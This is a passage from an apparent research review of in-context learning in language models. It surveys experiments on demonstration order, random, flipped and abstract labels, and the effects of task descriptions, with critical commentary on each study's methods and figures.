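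The posteriors agreed for a diabetes dataset and disagreed for a heart disease dataset. On two other datasets, GPT-3.5-turbo stopped behaving like a linear model once the prompt included demonstrations, so the comparison was not meaningful. Capstick and colleagues also prompted the model directly for a prior over the weights. This stated prior differed from the one implied by the model's predictions, which was often centred near zero, as if the predictions did not draw on the information in the stated prior. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model and only two datasets gave usable comparisons, but the method tests the updating step itself, which accuracy scores can't measure.

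Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, compared Qwen-3 models with Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for learning curves of unknown shape. Its prior specifies how smooth the curves are and over what distance their values stay related. Akata and colleagues drew functions from known priors of this kind and gave the models up to 49 noisy demonstrations. The models' average errors approached those of the Gaussian process as demonstrations accumulated, and the 14- and 32-billion-weight models did better than the 8-billion-weight one.

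The models also did much better than a rule that copies the output of the nearest demonstration, which Akata and colleagues take as evidence against simple copying. But they report the same variance for the functions as for the noise. If so, always answering zero would be at least as accurate as the copying rule, so beating it is weak evidence of learning. On some rapidly varying functions, the models had lower errors than the Gaussian process. No method can beat the true Bayesian predictor on average, so these lower errors must be due to chance or an imperfect baseline.

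Two predictors can make similar errors without having similar priors. Akata and colleagues also tested which Gaussian process made the models' predictions most probable. With a single input variable, it was the one that produced the roughest functions of those compared, even when the demonstrations came from smooth functions. This is partly an artefact, because a prior for rough functions spreads its predictions widely and so rarely makes any answer very improbable. After a correction for this effect, smoother functions fitted better in some cases, but the models still seemed to expect values to change over shorter distances.

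### Averaging over orders

If order is irrelevant to a task, one can run the model on several orders of the same demonstrations and average the probabilities. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) do this in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* to make a model's predictions approximately order-invariant before separating its uncertainty about the task from randomness in the data. An exact average requires every order, and eight demonstrations have 40,320, so in practice researchers sample a few.

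Averaging over orders brings modest gains for ordinary prompts. Chlon and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 orders of eight demonstrations on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The log loss fell from 0.7235 to 0.7212, and accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, a change within the margin of error. Most of the questions that the averaged predictions got wrong were ones the model got wrong in every order. On multiple-choice questions made from school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders reduced the log loss from 1.542 to 1.495 and left accuracy at about 43%.

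Even a perfect average over orders doesn't guarantee the martingale property. Suppose a predictor uses only the numbers of heads h and tails t, but its forecast of heads, h² / (h² + t²), exaggerates the difference between them. After three heads and one tail, it forecasts 0.9. An imagined head would raise this to 0.941 and an imagined tail would lower it to 0.692, so the expected forecast after one imagined flip is 0.916. The predictor is already order-invariant, so averaging over orders wouldn't remove this drift. The larger models in the coin experiment of Samanta and colleagues made a similar error when they overshot the Bayesian forecast.

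Jayasekera and colleagues therefore impose a second condition. Their method has the model generate answers to additional inputs, and they accept only inputs for which these answers leave the original prediction nearly unchanged on average. This brings the predictions closer to what a Bayesian would produce, but they have to enforce the condition because the model doesn't reliably meet it by itself.

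## Experiments that change the labels in the demonstrations

A model could give the same answer for every order of its demonstrations and still ignore which label goes with which input. Tests of exchangeability can't detect this, because they move each label along with its input. To find out whether a model uses the pairing, researchers keep the inputs and change the labels by drawing them at random, swapping them systematically, or replacing them with words unrelated to the task.

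### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the label in every demonstration with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels, and found that this had surprisingly little effect. They used six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. One of them, MetaICL, was GPT-2 Large with further training on prompts made of demonstrations. They scored each model both directly and by channel scoring (how probable the input is after each label), which makes 12 set-ups. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, but ran the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations.

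Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even with every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. Adding demonstrations beyond eight barely improved performance, even when the labels were correct, whereas a conventional classifier usually keeps improving with more examples.

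Some of these losses are small because the models performed poorly even with correct labels. Min and colleagues note that three of the directly scored models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so random labels couldn't make them much worse.

They then separated four aspects of a demonstration and changed each one, using MetaICL and GPT-J on nine datasets. They measured the drop in performance from changing the input text or the label words against demonstrations that already had random labels.

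| Aspect | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of input and label | Random labels from the right set | Loss of 0 to 5 points (all 12 set-ups) |
| Input text | Random sentences from another corpus | Loss of 3 to 16 points, except in MetaICL with direct scoring |
| Label words | Random English words as labels | Loss of 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
| Format | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as having no demonstrations, or worse |

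The difference between the scoring methods makes sense because direct scoring requires the model to produce the label, so it helps to have seen the options, while channel scoring already gives the model the label.

MetaICL with direct scoring kept 95% of its gain in classification when the demonstrations were random sentences paired with random labels from the correct set. Only the layout and the label words in these prompts matched the task, so the demonstrations could convey only the form of the answer. Showing the form of the answer is probably also how demonstrations helped GPT-3 on LAMBADA. MetaICL is an extreme case, though, and Min and colleagues suspect that its extra training taught it to rely on the simplest features of a prompt.

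Min and colleagues are more careful about the limits of this finding in the body of their paper than in the abstract, where they write that correct demonstrations "are in fact not required". The effect of random labels varies widely between datasets, which can't be seen in their averages. On Financial PhraseBank, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues tested only classification and multiple choice, and they expect artificial tasks to depend more on the labels.

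They also distinguish two senses of "learn". In the strict sense, a model learns a task if it picks up the correspondence between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, and they conclude that their models don't. In the broader sense, learning includes adapting to the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, which their models do. Task learning, as opposed to task recognition, requires learning in the strict sense.

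### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

In a two-way task, about half of all random labels are correct, so the demonstrations contain no consistent rule. Researchers still score the model against the true answers, and the experiment measures how much random labels reduce accuracy on a task the model may already be able to do. Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts the usual meaning of the words. They test whether the model will follow the demonstrations against its prior. Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" give no hint of the answer, so the model can find the rule only from how inputs are paired with labels.

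Four imaginary sentiment classifiers illustrate the difference. The random labels here are half right and half wrong.

| How the classifier works | Random labels | Flipped labels | "Foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the task and ignores the pairing | Correct | Correct | Guesses |
| Weighs two stored rules, normal and flipped | Correct | Flipped | Guesses |
| Starts from the usual meaning and adjusts its rule to every pair | Correct | Flipped, given enough pairs | Follows the new rule |
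| Fits a rule to the demonstrations alone | Guesses | Flipped | Follows the new rule |

Random labels don't affect three of the four. Only one of those three ignores how inputs are paired with labels. For the other two, the correct and incorrect pairs cancel out, as they did for the two-hypothesis reasoner in the Bayesian calculation. One of these two recognises stored tasks and the other learns new ones, so insensitivity to random labels doesn't distinguish recognition from learning.

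Sensitivity to random labels doesn't show whether a model learns a task from the demonstrations or only recognises a stored one, either. A model that only recognises stored tasks would also guess at random if one of those tasks had labels unrelated to the inputs.

### How much correct labels matter

Within months, other researchers found much larger effects. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results:

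accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

They call the slope β₁ the *sensitivity*. Across 17 classification datasets it was as high as 0.309, meaning that each additional percentage point of correct labels raised accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that slope, switching from correct to random labels in a two-way task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, and switching to entirely wrong labels would lower it by about 31. The largest effect was on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. On a few datasets the slope was slightly negative.

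The two papers used largely the same datasets and some of the same models, so the choice of method must explain much of the disagreement. Yoo and colleagues mostly used direct scoring and measured accuracy. The comparison they most criticise used channel scoring, macro-F1 (which gives every class equal weight) and only five datasets. Yoo and colleagues found that channel scoring lowers sensitivity. They also found that the models could hardly do the task on the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, which supports the explanation that some of the losses were small because the models had little performance to lose.

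Some of the datasets Yoo and colleagues used are imbalanced, which may have skewed their results. If 90% of the examples are harmless, replacing every label with the wrong one also makes "hateful" the most common label in the prompt, and the model may simply repeat it. When they repeated the test with balanced demonstrations, sensitivity fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights.

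Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, examined the probabilities that models assign to labels. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the context window. Random labels may leave a model's answer unchanged while making the model much less confident. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy doesn't change, but the log likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) clearly falls.

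With LLaMA-2-70B, random labels lowered the average log likelihood on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.51 on the SST-2 film reviews and 0.80 on AG News, which sorts news stories by topic. The logarithms are natural, so a drop of 0.51 means the probability of the correct label fell by a factor of about 1.7 on average. The drop was small on some harder tasks, such as 0.04 on a paraphrase test. In smaller models, the drop on harder tasks was often close to zero, but those models did little or no better than guessing on these tasks even with correct labels.

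Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier experiment found so little:

- It did not measure probabilities.
- It normally stopped at 16 demonstrations, and the damage from random labels grows with the number.
- Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly.
- Some of its models were close to guessing on some tasks.

The measurements of Min and colleagues have held up for the set-ups they tested, and so has their finding that format and label words matter in their own right. Their general conclusion that models don't use the pairing of inputs with labels has not held up, even for small models of a later generation. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models with about 1 to 1.5 billion weights on 16 datasets adapted from the 2022 experiment. Three were transformers, two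 were state-space models (which compress the text so far into a running memory instead of looking back at every token), and two combined both designs. The share of correct labels affected the performance of all seven. When no more than a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made performance worse.

### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. They tested models of several sizes from OpenAI and Google on six two-way or similar classification tasks and scored the answers against the true labels. A model with 90% accuracy when no labels were flipped would fall to 10% if all were flipped and it followed the flipped rule perfectly.

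OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came fairly close to following the flipped labels completely. Its score fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. The lowest score among the base versions of Google's PaLM was 31%. Small models changed their answers only slightly, and the GPT-3 models' scores fell no lower than about 50%.

In a two-way task, these prompts contained 32 flipped pairs, more than enough to overcome any reasonable prior against the flipped rule. The GPT-3 models behaved more like a Bayesian reasoner that gave unrelated labels some prior probability but flipped labels none. However, an average near 50% could also result from accuracy changing by different amounts on different tasks.

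Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with model size. The evidence for size itself is weaker than it looks. They count even GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, as "small" because it behaved like the small models, and OpenAI had not published the sizes of its newer models. Within PaLM, where only the size varied, larger base models did follow flipped labels more. Instruction training also complicates the comparison because it can make a model rely more on the usual meaning of the labels.

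The pairing of inputs and labels affects the answer, but Kossen and colleagues also found that performance levels off when the labels contradict the model's preferences from pretraining, so adding demonstrations does not fully overcome those preferences. Additional prompting helped but didn't produce the desired behaviour. Their result is compatible with the 22.5% of text-davinci-002, which was still more than twice the error rate of a perfect follower.

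Another test changed the labelling rule partway through the prompt, and the models gave more weight to the demonstrations nearest the query. This is a problem for the assumption that order is irrelevant, although a reasoner who thought the rule might change would also favour recent demonstrations.

### Do small models adopt inverted labels?

Two papers appear to disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels from demonstrations. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks, with up to eight demonstrations, and concludes that the models cannot flip their labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) conclude that all seven of their models learned the flipped task.

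The main statistic in *Semantic Anchors* is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. It counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label. No answer can match both, because inverting a label always changes it. The rate is therefore no evidence about the models, since it would be zero for any model, even one that followed the inverted rule perfectly.

The accuracy figures are more useful. The table gives them for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight demonstrations in the last two columns.

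| Dataset | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| AG News (topics) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all eight | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On SST-2, the model gave the inverted label 52.6% of the time, up from about 10% without demonstrations. It had moved a long way towards the inverted rule but had not adopted it. The shift continued, and may have accelerated, as demonstrations were added. On the sentiment tasks, one inverted demonstration lowered accuracy against the original labels by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The experiment used at most eight demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the model would have adopted the inverted rule after 32. The prompts also told the model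 to classify the sentiment as positive or negative in the ordinary way, which contradicted the demonstrations.

Wang, Tse and Zhu instead measured success as the improvement over the score without demonstrations. They replaced the labels in both the demonstrations and the test questions according to a fixed one-to-one rule. A model that has never seen this rule gives ordinary answers, so it starts with a very low score and can improve a great deal just by starting to guess. By this measure, the SST-2 result in *Semantic Anchors* would be a gain of 43 points. The two papers may therefore report much the same behaviour, one as an improvement over the starting score and the other as the remaining shortfall.

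Krishna Kumar also argues that correct demonstrations only refine what a model already does, but the SST-2 results are weak evidence for this. With eight demonstrations, 86.4% of the answers were both correct and the same as the answers without any. The two sets of answers had accuracies of 90.4% and 92.5%, so both had to be correct on at least 82.9% of the questions, and would be on 83.6% if their errors were independent, which is only slightly below 86.4%. On QQP, where accuracy nearly doubled, the model kept its original answer on just 34.9% of the questions, which is hard to describe as refinement.

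### Meaningless labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They define recognition as a prediction that depends on the inputs and the labels but not on how they are paired:

P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, inputs, labels)

Pan et al. (2023) used random labels to measure how well models recognize a task from its demonstrations. To measure how well models learn the mapping from inputs to labels, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed the instructions. They found that some models associate even "0" with "negative", so they randomly reassigned the new labels to classes for every prompt. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT base models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets.

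With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large ones improved steadily with more demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary correct ones. LLaMA-65B also improved, but it still did worse with abstract labels than with correct ones.

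Pan and colleagues conclude that recognition is present at every model size and does not improve with scale, while learning appears only in large models. Their evidence on learning is convincing, but random labels are an imperfect measure of recognition because wrong labels reduce the accuracy of a model that uses the pairing of inputs and labels. Larger models may recognise tasks better but also lose more accuracy from wrong labels, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving accuracy flat as model size increases.

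Wei and colleagues found the same effect of model size when they replaced ordinary labels with "foo" and "bar". The change hurt small models much more than large ones, and extra demonstrations helped large models more. Task difficulty also mattered. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, and only the version with 540 billion did well. Even small models could sort film reviews into "foo" and "bar".

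The choice of symbols makes some difference. Pan and colleagues got better results with numbers and letters than with symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because numbers and letters are more common in training text. Yoo and colleagues found that letters and numbers also worked better than random tokens from the vocabulary, which have unrelated associations. All these replacements, when correctly paired with inputs, did better than ordinary label words paired at random, so correct pairing can matter more than the meaning of the words.

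Success with abstract labels still might not require much learning. A model that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones only has to match each symbol to a class. Two classes allow two possible assignments, so a single clear demonstration could show which is correct, but four classes allow 24. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps patterns in the prompt back to concepts from its training.

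Kossen and colleagues weakened this explanation by testing whether models could identify who wrote each of the private messages that two of them had exchanged. The messages could not have been in the training data, and the models could not have learned there how either person wrote. LLaMA-2 models still did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models may have learned in training that writers differ in features such as length or punctuation, but they had to learn from the demonstrations which features belonged to which author.

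The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. If so, we can't tell from a model's final performance how well it can do either one.

### New tasks made from known parts

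Perhaps a model handles new labels by combining tasks it already knows. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, call this the structured task hypothesis. To label reviews "foo" and "bar", the model would first judge the sentiment and then translate the result into the new word. If z is the intermediate judgement, the probability of the label r for the review x is

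P(r | x) = Σ P(r | z) × P(z | x), summed over all z

Suppose the model judges sentiment correctly 95% of the time and translates 93% of its judgements correctly. In a two-way task, a wrong judgement translated wrongly gives the right label, so the model gives the right label with probability 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.89.

Li and colleagues compared this hypothesis with two others, using LLaMA-2 on two sentiment tasks and AG News. To test one alternative, that models can only select a task from their training, they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens. LLaMA-2-70B's macro-F1 was near chance with few demonstrations but rose above 80% with more, which counts against this alternative.

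The other possibility is that the model runs a general learning algorithm on the demonstrations. They tested this by keeping the labels unchanged and applying a fixed function to the input text, including template words such as "Review". LLaMA-2-70B then scored near or below chance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing.

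This is good evidence against an algorithm that learns equally well from any input, but weaker evidence against learning in general. A learning algorithm inside a language model would presumably work on the model's representation of the text, in which similar meanings lie close together. Transforming the text destroys that representation, so such an algorithm would also fail. The classifier also did only slightly better than guessing.

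To test for composition directly, Li and colleagues isolated the translation step. They gave the model pairs such as "positive" and an arbitrary token, then asked it to translate a label that had already appeared in the prompt. Across 500 random translations, those that were easier for the model on their own also tended to be easier when it had to classify reviews with them, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.42. The hypothesis predicts this positive relationship, but correlations of this size account for less than a fifth of the variation.

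Familiar translations were much easier to learn. On DBPedia, a topic dataset with many classes, the model scored 95.8% when each label was replaced with a synonym, 84.5% with an antonym, and 59.8% with a random token. Li and colleagues also built chains of synonyms of synonyms, which can pair seemingly unrelated words such as "positive" and "tang". The model could still learn these pairs, though longer chains were generally harder.

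The synonym chains are meant to explain how a random-looking label could be a combination of known tasks. They also make the hypothesis difficult to refute, because with long enough chains almost any pair of words would count as familiar. Composing known tasks reduces how much the model has to learn, but the model still has to work out from the demonstrations which translation is in use. For the familiarity assumption to hold, the prior would have to cover combinations of training tasks as well as the tasks themselves.

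### When more demonstrations are not enough

A model can fail to learn some rules from its prompt even when the demonstrations contain enough information. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 27B a parity task, in which it reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and writes "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. With 300 demonstrations in its prompt, the model got barely 2% of the strings entirely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got all of them right.

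The scoring is strict because one wrong digit makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, a score of 2% would mean getting about 82% of the digits right. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, reached about 20% with 100 demonstrations. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the comparison with fine-tuning uses the same model and fewer examples, so the failure comes from how the model used its prompt, not from the data or the model's size.

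The same contrast appeared on 23 varied reasoning tasks. With 30 examples available, Gemma-2 27B averaged 64.6% accuracy with demonstrations in the prompt and 62.6% with fine-tuning. With nearly all the data available, usually 150 examples, it averaged 64.2% with demonstrations and 72.6% with fine-tuning. Kossen and colleagues found that probabilities can keep improving after accuracy levels off, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that the extra demonstrations had no effect.

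De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that only experiments can establish how well it works. The argument against calling it learning is that the model doesn't explicitly encode what it observes and instead relies on prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt. The experiments cover four models and nine families of tasks based on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They use 0 to 100 demonstrations and several styles of prompt, with 1.89 million predictions per model. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations, and the differences between models narrowed.

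Learning in the mathematical sense means probably approximately correct learning, the framework Wies and colleagues used to argue that in-context learning is mostly identifying the task. A model could meet this standard just by picking the right task from a stored list, so the formal definition doesn't distinguish recognizing a task from learning one. Formal languages are still a useful test because the label words give little help with the answer.

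### Copying the nearest example

Models can also get the right answer by copying the most similar demonstration. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because similar inputs usually have the same label. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which copying and following the rule lead to different answers.

Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one example, "big" adds "-or", "small" adds "-il", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the fourth, "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two:

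P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(rule answer))

Six of the 17 models clearly favored the answer from a similar demonstration, with a P(copy) of at least 0.70, even though the prompt stated the rule. Eight models had a P(copy) of at most 0.30, and three were in between. Removing the nearest example made the copied answer less likely, while removing unrelated lines had little effect. These results count against the assumption that a model infers a single task from the whole prompt and applies it to the query, at least for those six models.

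Pythia-12B tended to copy, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule, so size did not determine the result. This also casts doubt on explaining the earlier label experiments by size alone, since larger models usually differ from smaller ones in their training too.

Further training reduced SmolLM2-1.7B's P(copy) from 0.82 to almost zero within 50 million tokens when 3% of the text consisted of documents that defined endings and then asked about them. Text that only contained definitions did not have this effect. After similar training, five models with 7 to 8 billion weights became nearly perfect at the endings task but showed no reliable gain on other tests of composition.

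A different kind of exercise improved the use of labels. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real documents so that each one contained a definition of a term, label or rule, followed by a question that depended on it. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the original documents. With made-up labels, the model trained on the exercises was more accurate by 17.6 points on TREC (types of question), 17.2 on DBPedia and 3.7 on Yahoo (topics). It was also more accurate on all three when the meanings of the ordinary labels were swapped. On the endings task, it still tended to copy.

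## Experiments that change the task description, and the effect of instruction training

Most of the label experiments kept the task description fixed or left it out. Changing the description tests whether it and the demonstrations are evidence about the same latent task. If they are, the description sets the probability of each possible task before the first demonstration, and each demonstration then shifts those probabilities.

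Suppose two candidate tasks are equally probable at the start. A description multiplies the odds of one of them by 20, and each demonstration multiplies the odds of the right one by 3. The table gives the posterior probability of the right task.

| Demonstrations | No description | Accurate description | Misleading description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 75% | 98% | 13% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 31% |
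| 4 | 99% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

An accurate description should therefore help most when there are few demonstrations, and add little once the demonstrations make the task clear. A misleading description should hurt performance, but more demonstrations should reverse the effect. An irrelevant description should have the same effect as no description, because it doesn't favour any task.

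### GPT-3 with and without a description

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with a random punctuation mark or space after each letter, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. They plotted accuracy against the number of demonstrations, with and without a task description, for models of several sizes. Adding a description or more demonstrations raised accuracy, and both gains were greater in larger models.

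Given only the description, the largest model recovered about 8% of the words. One demonstration raised this to 45%, and 100 raised it to 67%. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 learns the task from the prompt, since it can hardly do the task without demonstrations. But a single example gives little information for learning a procedure, and it may just have clarified which procedure the description referred to.

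GPT-3 scored below 0.5% at reading words spelled backwards, even with 100 demonstrations. Descriptions and demonstrations can identify a task without giving the model the ability to do it, so a description that doesn't help is evidence against the assumption only if the model can do the task.

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 14 points higher with few-shot prompts than with one-shot prompts. Both used the same format, so the gain came from the extra demonstrations, which were solved items such as "Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". A sentence asking for one word might have conveyed the same information. If so, under the Bayesian account, it would have reduced the need for demonstrations.

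Demonstrations also raised GPT-3's accuracy on two sets of factual questions, but much more on WebQuestions (from 14.4% to 41.5%) than on TriviaQA (from 64.3% to 71.2%). Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unusual for GPT-3. If so, the demonstrations helped more where the expected kind of answer was less familiar to the model.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

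Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accurate templates asked whether the second sentence was true given the first, using wording such as "Are we justified in saying that". Misleading templates asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as one about boiling bonito flakes. "Null" templates contained only the two sentences.

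With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 did about equally well with accurate, misleading and irrelevant instructions. With null templates, its accuracy was below 50%, which is no better than guessing. (Webson and Pavlick also report results with examples for several smaller models, but they fine-tuned those models on the examples, so only the GPT-3 result concerns in-context learning.)

The misleading instructions did no harm, which is compatible with the Bayesian account. GPT-3 was barely above chance without demonstrations, so its performance must have come mostly from the demonstrations, and 16 of them could well outweigh a bad description. It is harder to explain why the null templates failed, because an irrelevant remark should help no more than no remark at all. One possible reason is that the null templates also lacked the quotation marks and question mark that present the second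 sentence as a claim to judge. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect with irrelevant templates.

They also tested T0, a family of instruction-trained models, without any demonstrations. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, did better with accurate instructions than with any other kind. Yet it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the second sentence was grammatical, the same score as with one of the accurate instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

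A Bayesian could reply that the inputs are evidence too. Two closely related sentences followed by a choice between "yes" and "no" look like an entailment problem, whatever the text between them. This reply is consistent with the assumption of a single latent task, but it means that the look of the input can outweigh an explicit request. T0++ was the T0 model most sensitive to wording, so later models with much more instruction training may well obey such requests more often.

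### When a description is worth including

*InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest support for the predicted pattern. It compared seven ways of choosing an instruction, using 13 models of 1.1 to 20 billion parameters on nine tasks. The options included no instruction, a generic one such as "Complete the following task:", human-written instructions from a public collection, and several kinds that a program generated or selected.

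The table shows how far accuracy was above or below the average for all the kinds of instruction, as a percentage of that average.

| Task | No instruction, no demonstrations | Human-written, no demonstrations | No instruction, with demonstrations | Human-written, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | −25.7 | +22.2 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −3.1 | +17.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
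| IMDB (film reviews) | −3.5 | +4.3 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Emotion (tweets) | −5.3 | +5.1 | +5.9 | −4.4 |

Without demonstrations, the human-written instructions were best on six of the nine tasks. When demonstrations were added, the choice of instruction made almost no difference on the factual questions, but instructions still mattered in classification, especially for models below 6 billion weights.

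On Emotion, the human-written instructions did worse than no instruction, which conflicts with the theory. An accurate description should become unnecessary as demonstrations accumulate, but it shouldn't do harm. When the prompt included demonstrations, no instruction or a generic one worked best on five of the nine tasks. Ajith and colleagues suggest that an instruction the model fails to understand acts as noise, which is plausible for models of this size and period. If so, the models weren't treating the instruction as the reliable evidence its author intended.

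### Asking the model to state the task

If descriptions and demonstrations concern the same latent task, a model should be able to go from one to the other. Under the usual independence assumption, the probability of a description I after demonstrations D is

P(I | D) = Σ P(I | θ) × P(θ | D), summed over all θ

A model that has inferred the task from examples should then give high probability to a correct description of it.

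Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, tested whether a model can infer an instruction from demonstrations. They used 24 tasks, such as forming plurals, translating words and making sentences more formal. In their prompt, a friend had read an instruction and written an output for each of five inputs. The prompt listed the five pairs and ended with "The instruction was". To score a generated instruction, they gave it to a model without any demonstrations and measured how well the model did the task.

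Honovich and colleagues compared instructions written by people with those written by the original GPT-3 and by text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained version. The human instructions led to an average score of 66.4, those from text-davinci-002 to 43.6 (65.7% of the human score), and those from GPT-3 to 6.5 (9.8%). Because text-davinci-002 also carried out the instructions, the scores may have favoured its own wording.

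GPT-3's failure is weaker evidence against a shared latent task than it appears from the numbers. Its typical continuation was "The friend's output was:", a reasonable next line in a story about a friend and a puzzle. A base model could have inferred the task and still assigned most of its probability to text that doesn't state it. However, the result does rule out treating a base model's descriptions as reliable reports of what it inferred.

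Some of text-davinci-002's wrong answers show that it had picked up something about the task, but they are too imprecise to show which rule it would apply to a new input. For plurals, it wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word", which fits "cat" and "cats" but not "child" and "children". For antonyms, it wrote "Reverse the input", which is nearly right if "reverse" refers to meaning but quite wrong if it refers to spelling. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examines whether task descriptions and demonstrations produce the same representation inside the network.

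### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Demonstrations can also fit more than one task. Tong and colleagues give the example of "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", which fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". The two rules give different answers for the United States. Adding "Australia → Sydney" would rule out "name the capital", since Sydney is not the capital.

They tested the effect with a task in which the model had to name a sport for each country. Some sets of demonstrations used distinctive national sports, which pointed to one rule, and others used sports that several rules could explain. With eight demonstrations, Qwen3-235B scored 60.2% after the distinctive examples and 20.2% after the ambiguous ones. The number of demonstrations was the same, so a count of examples is a poor measure of how much evidence a prompt contains. (The distinctive examples may also have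 resembled the test answers more closely, which would account for some of the difference.)

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied which rule a model chooses when the examples support two equally well. In one case, the reviews labelled 1 were all positive film reviews, and those labelled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews. The labels could stand for sentiment or for topic, so the model's label for a positive restaurant review shows which rule it follows.

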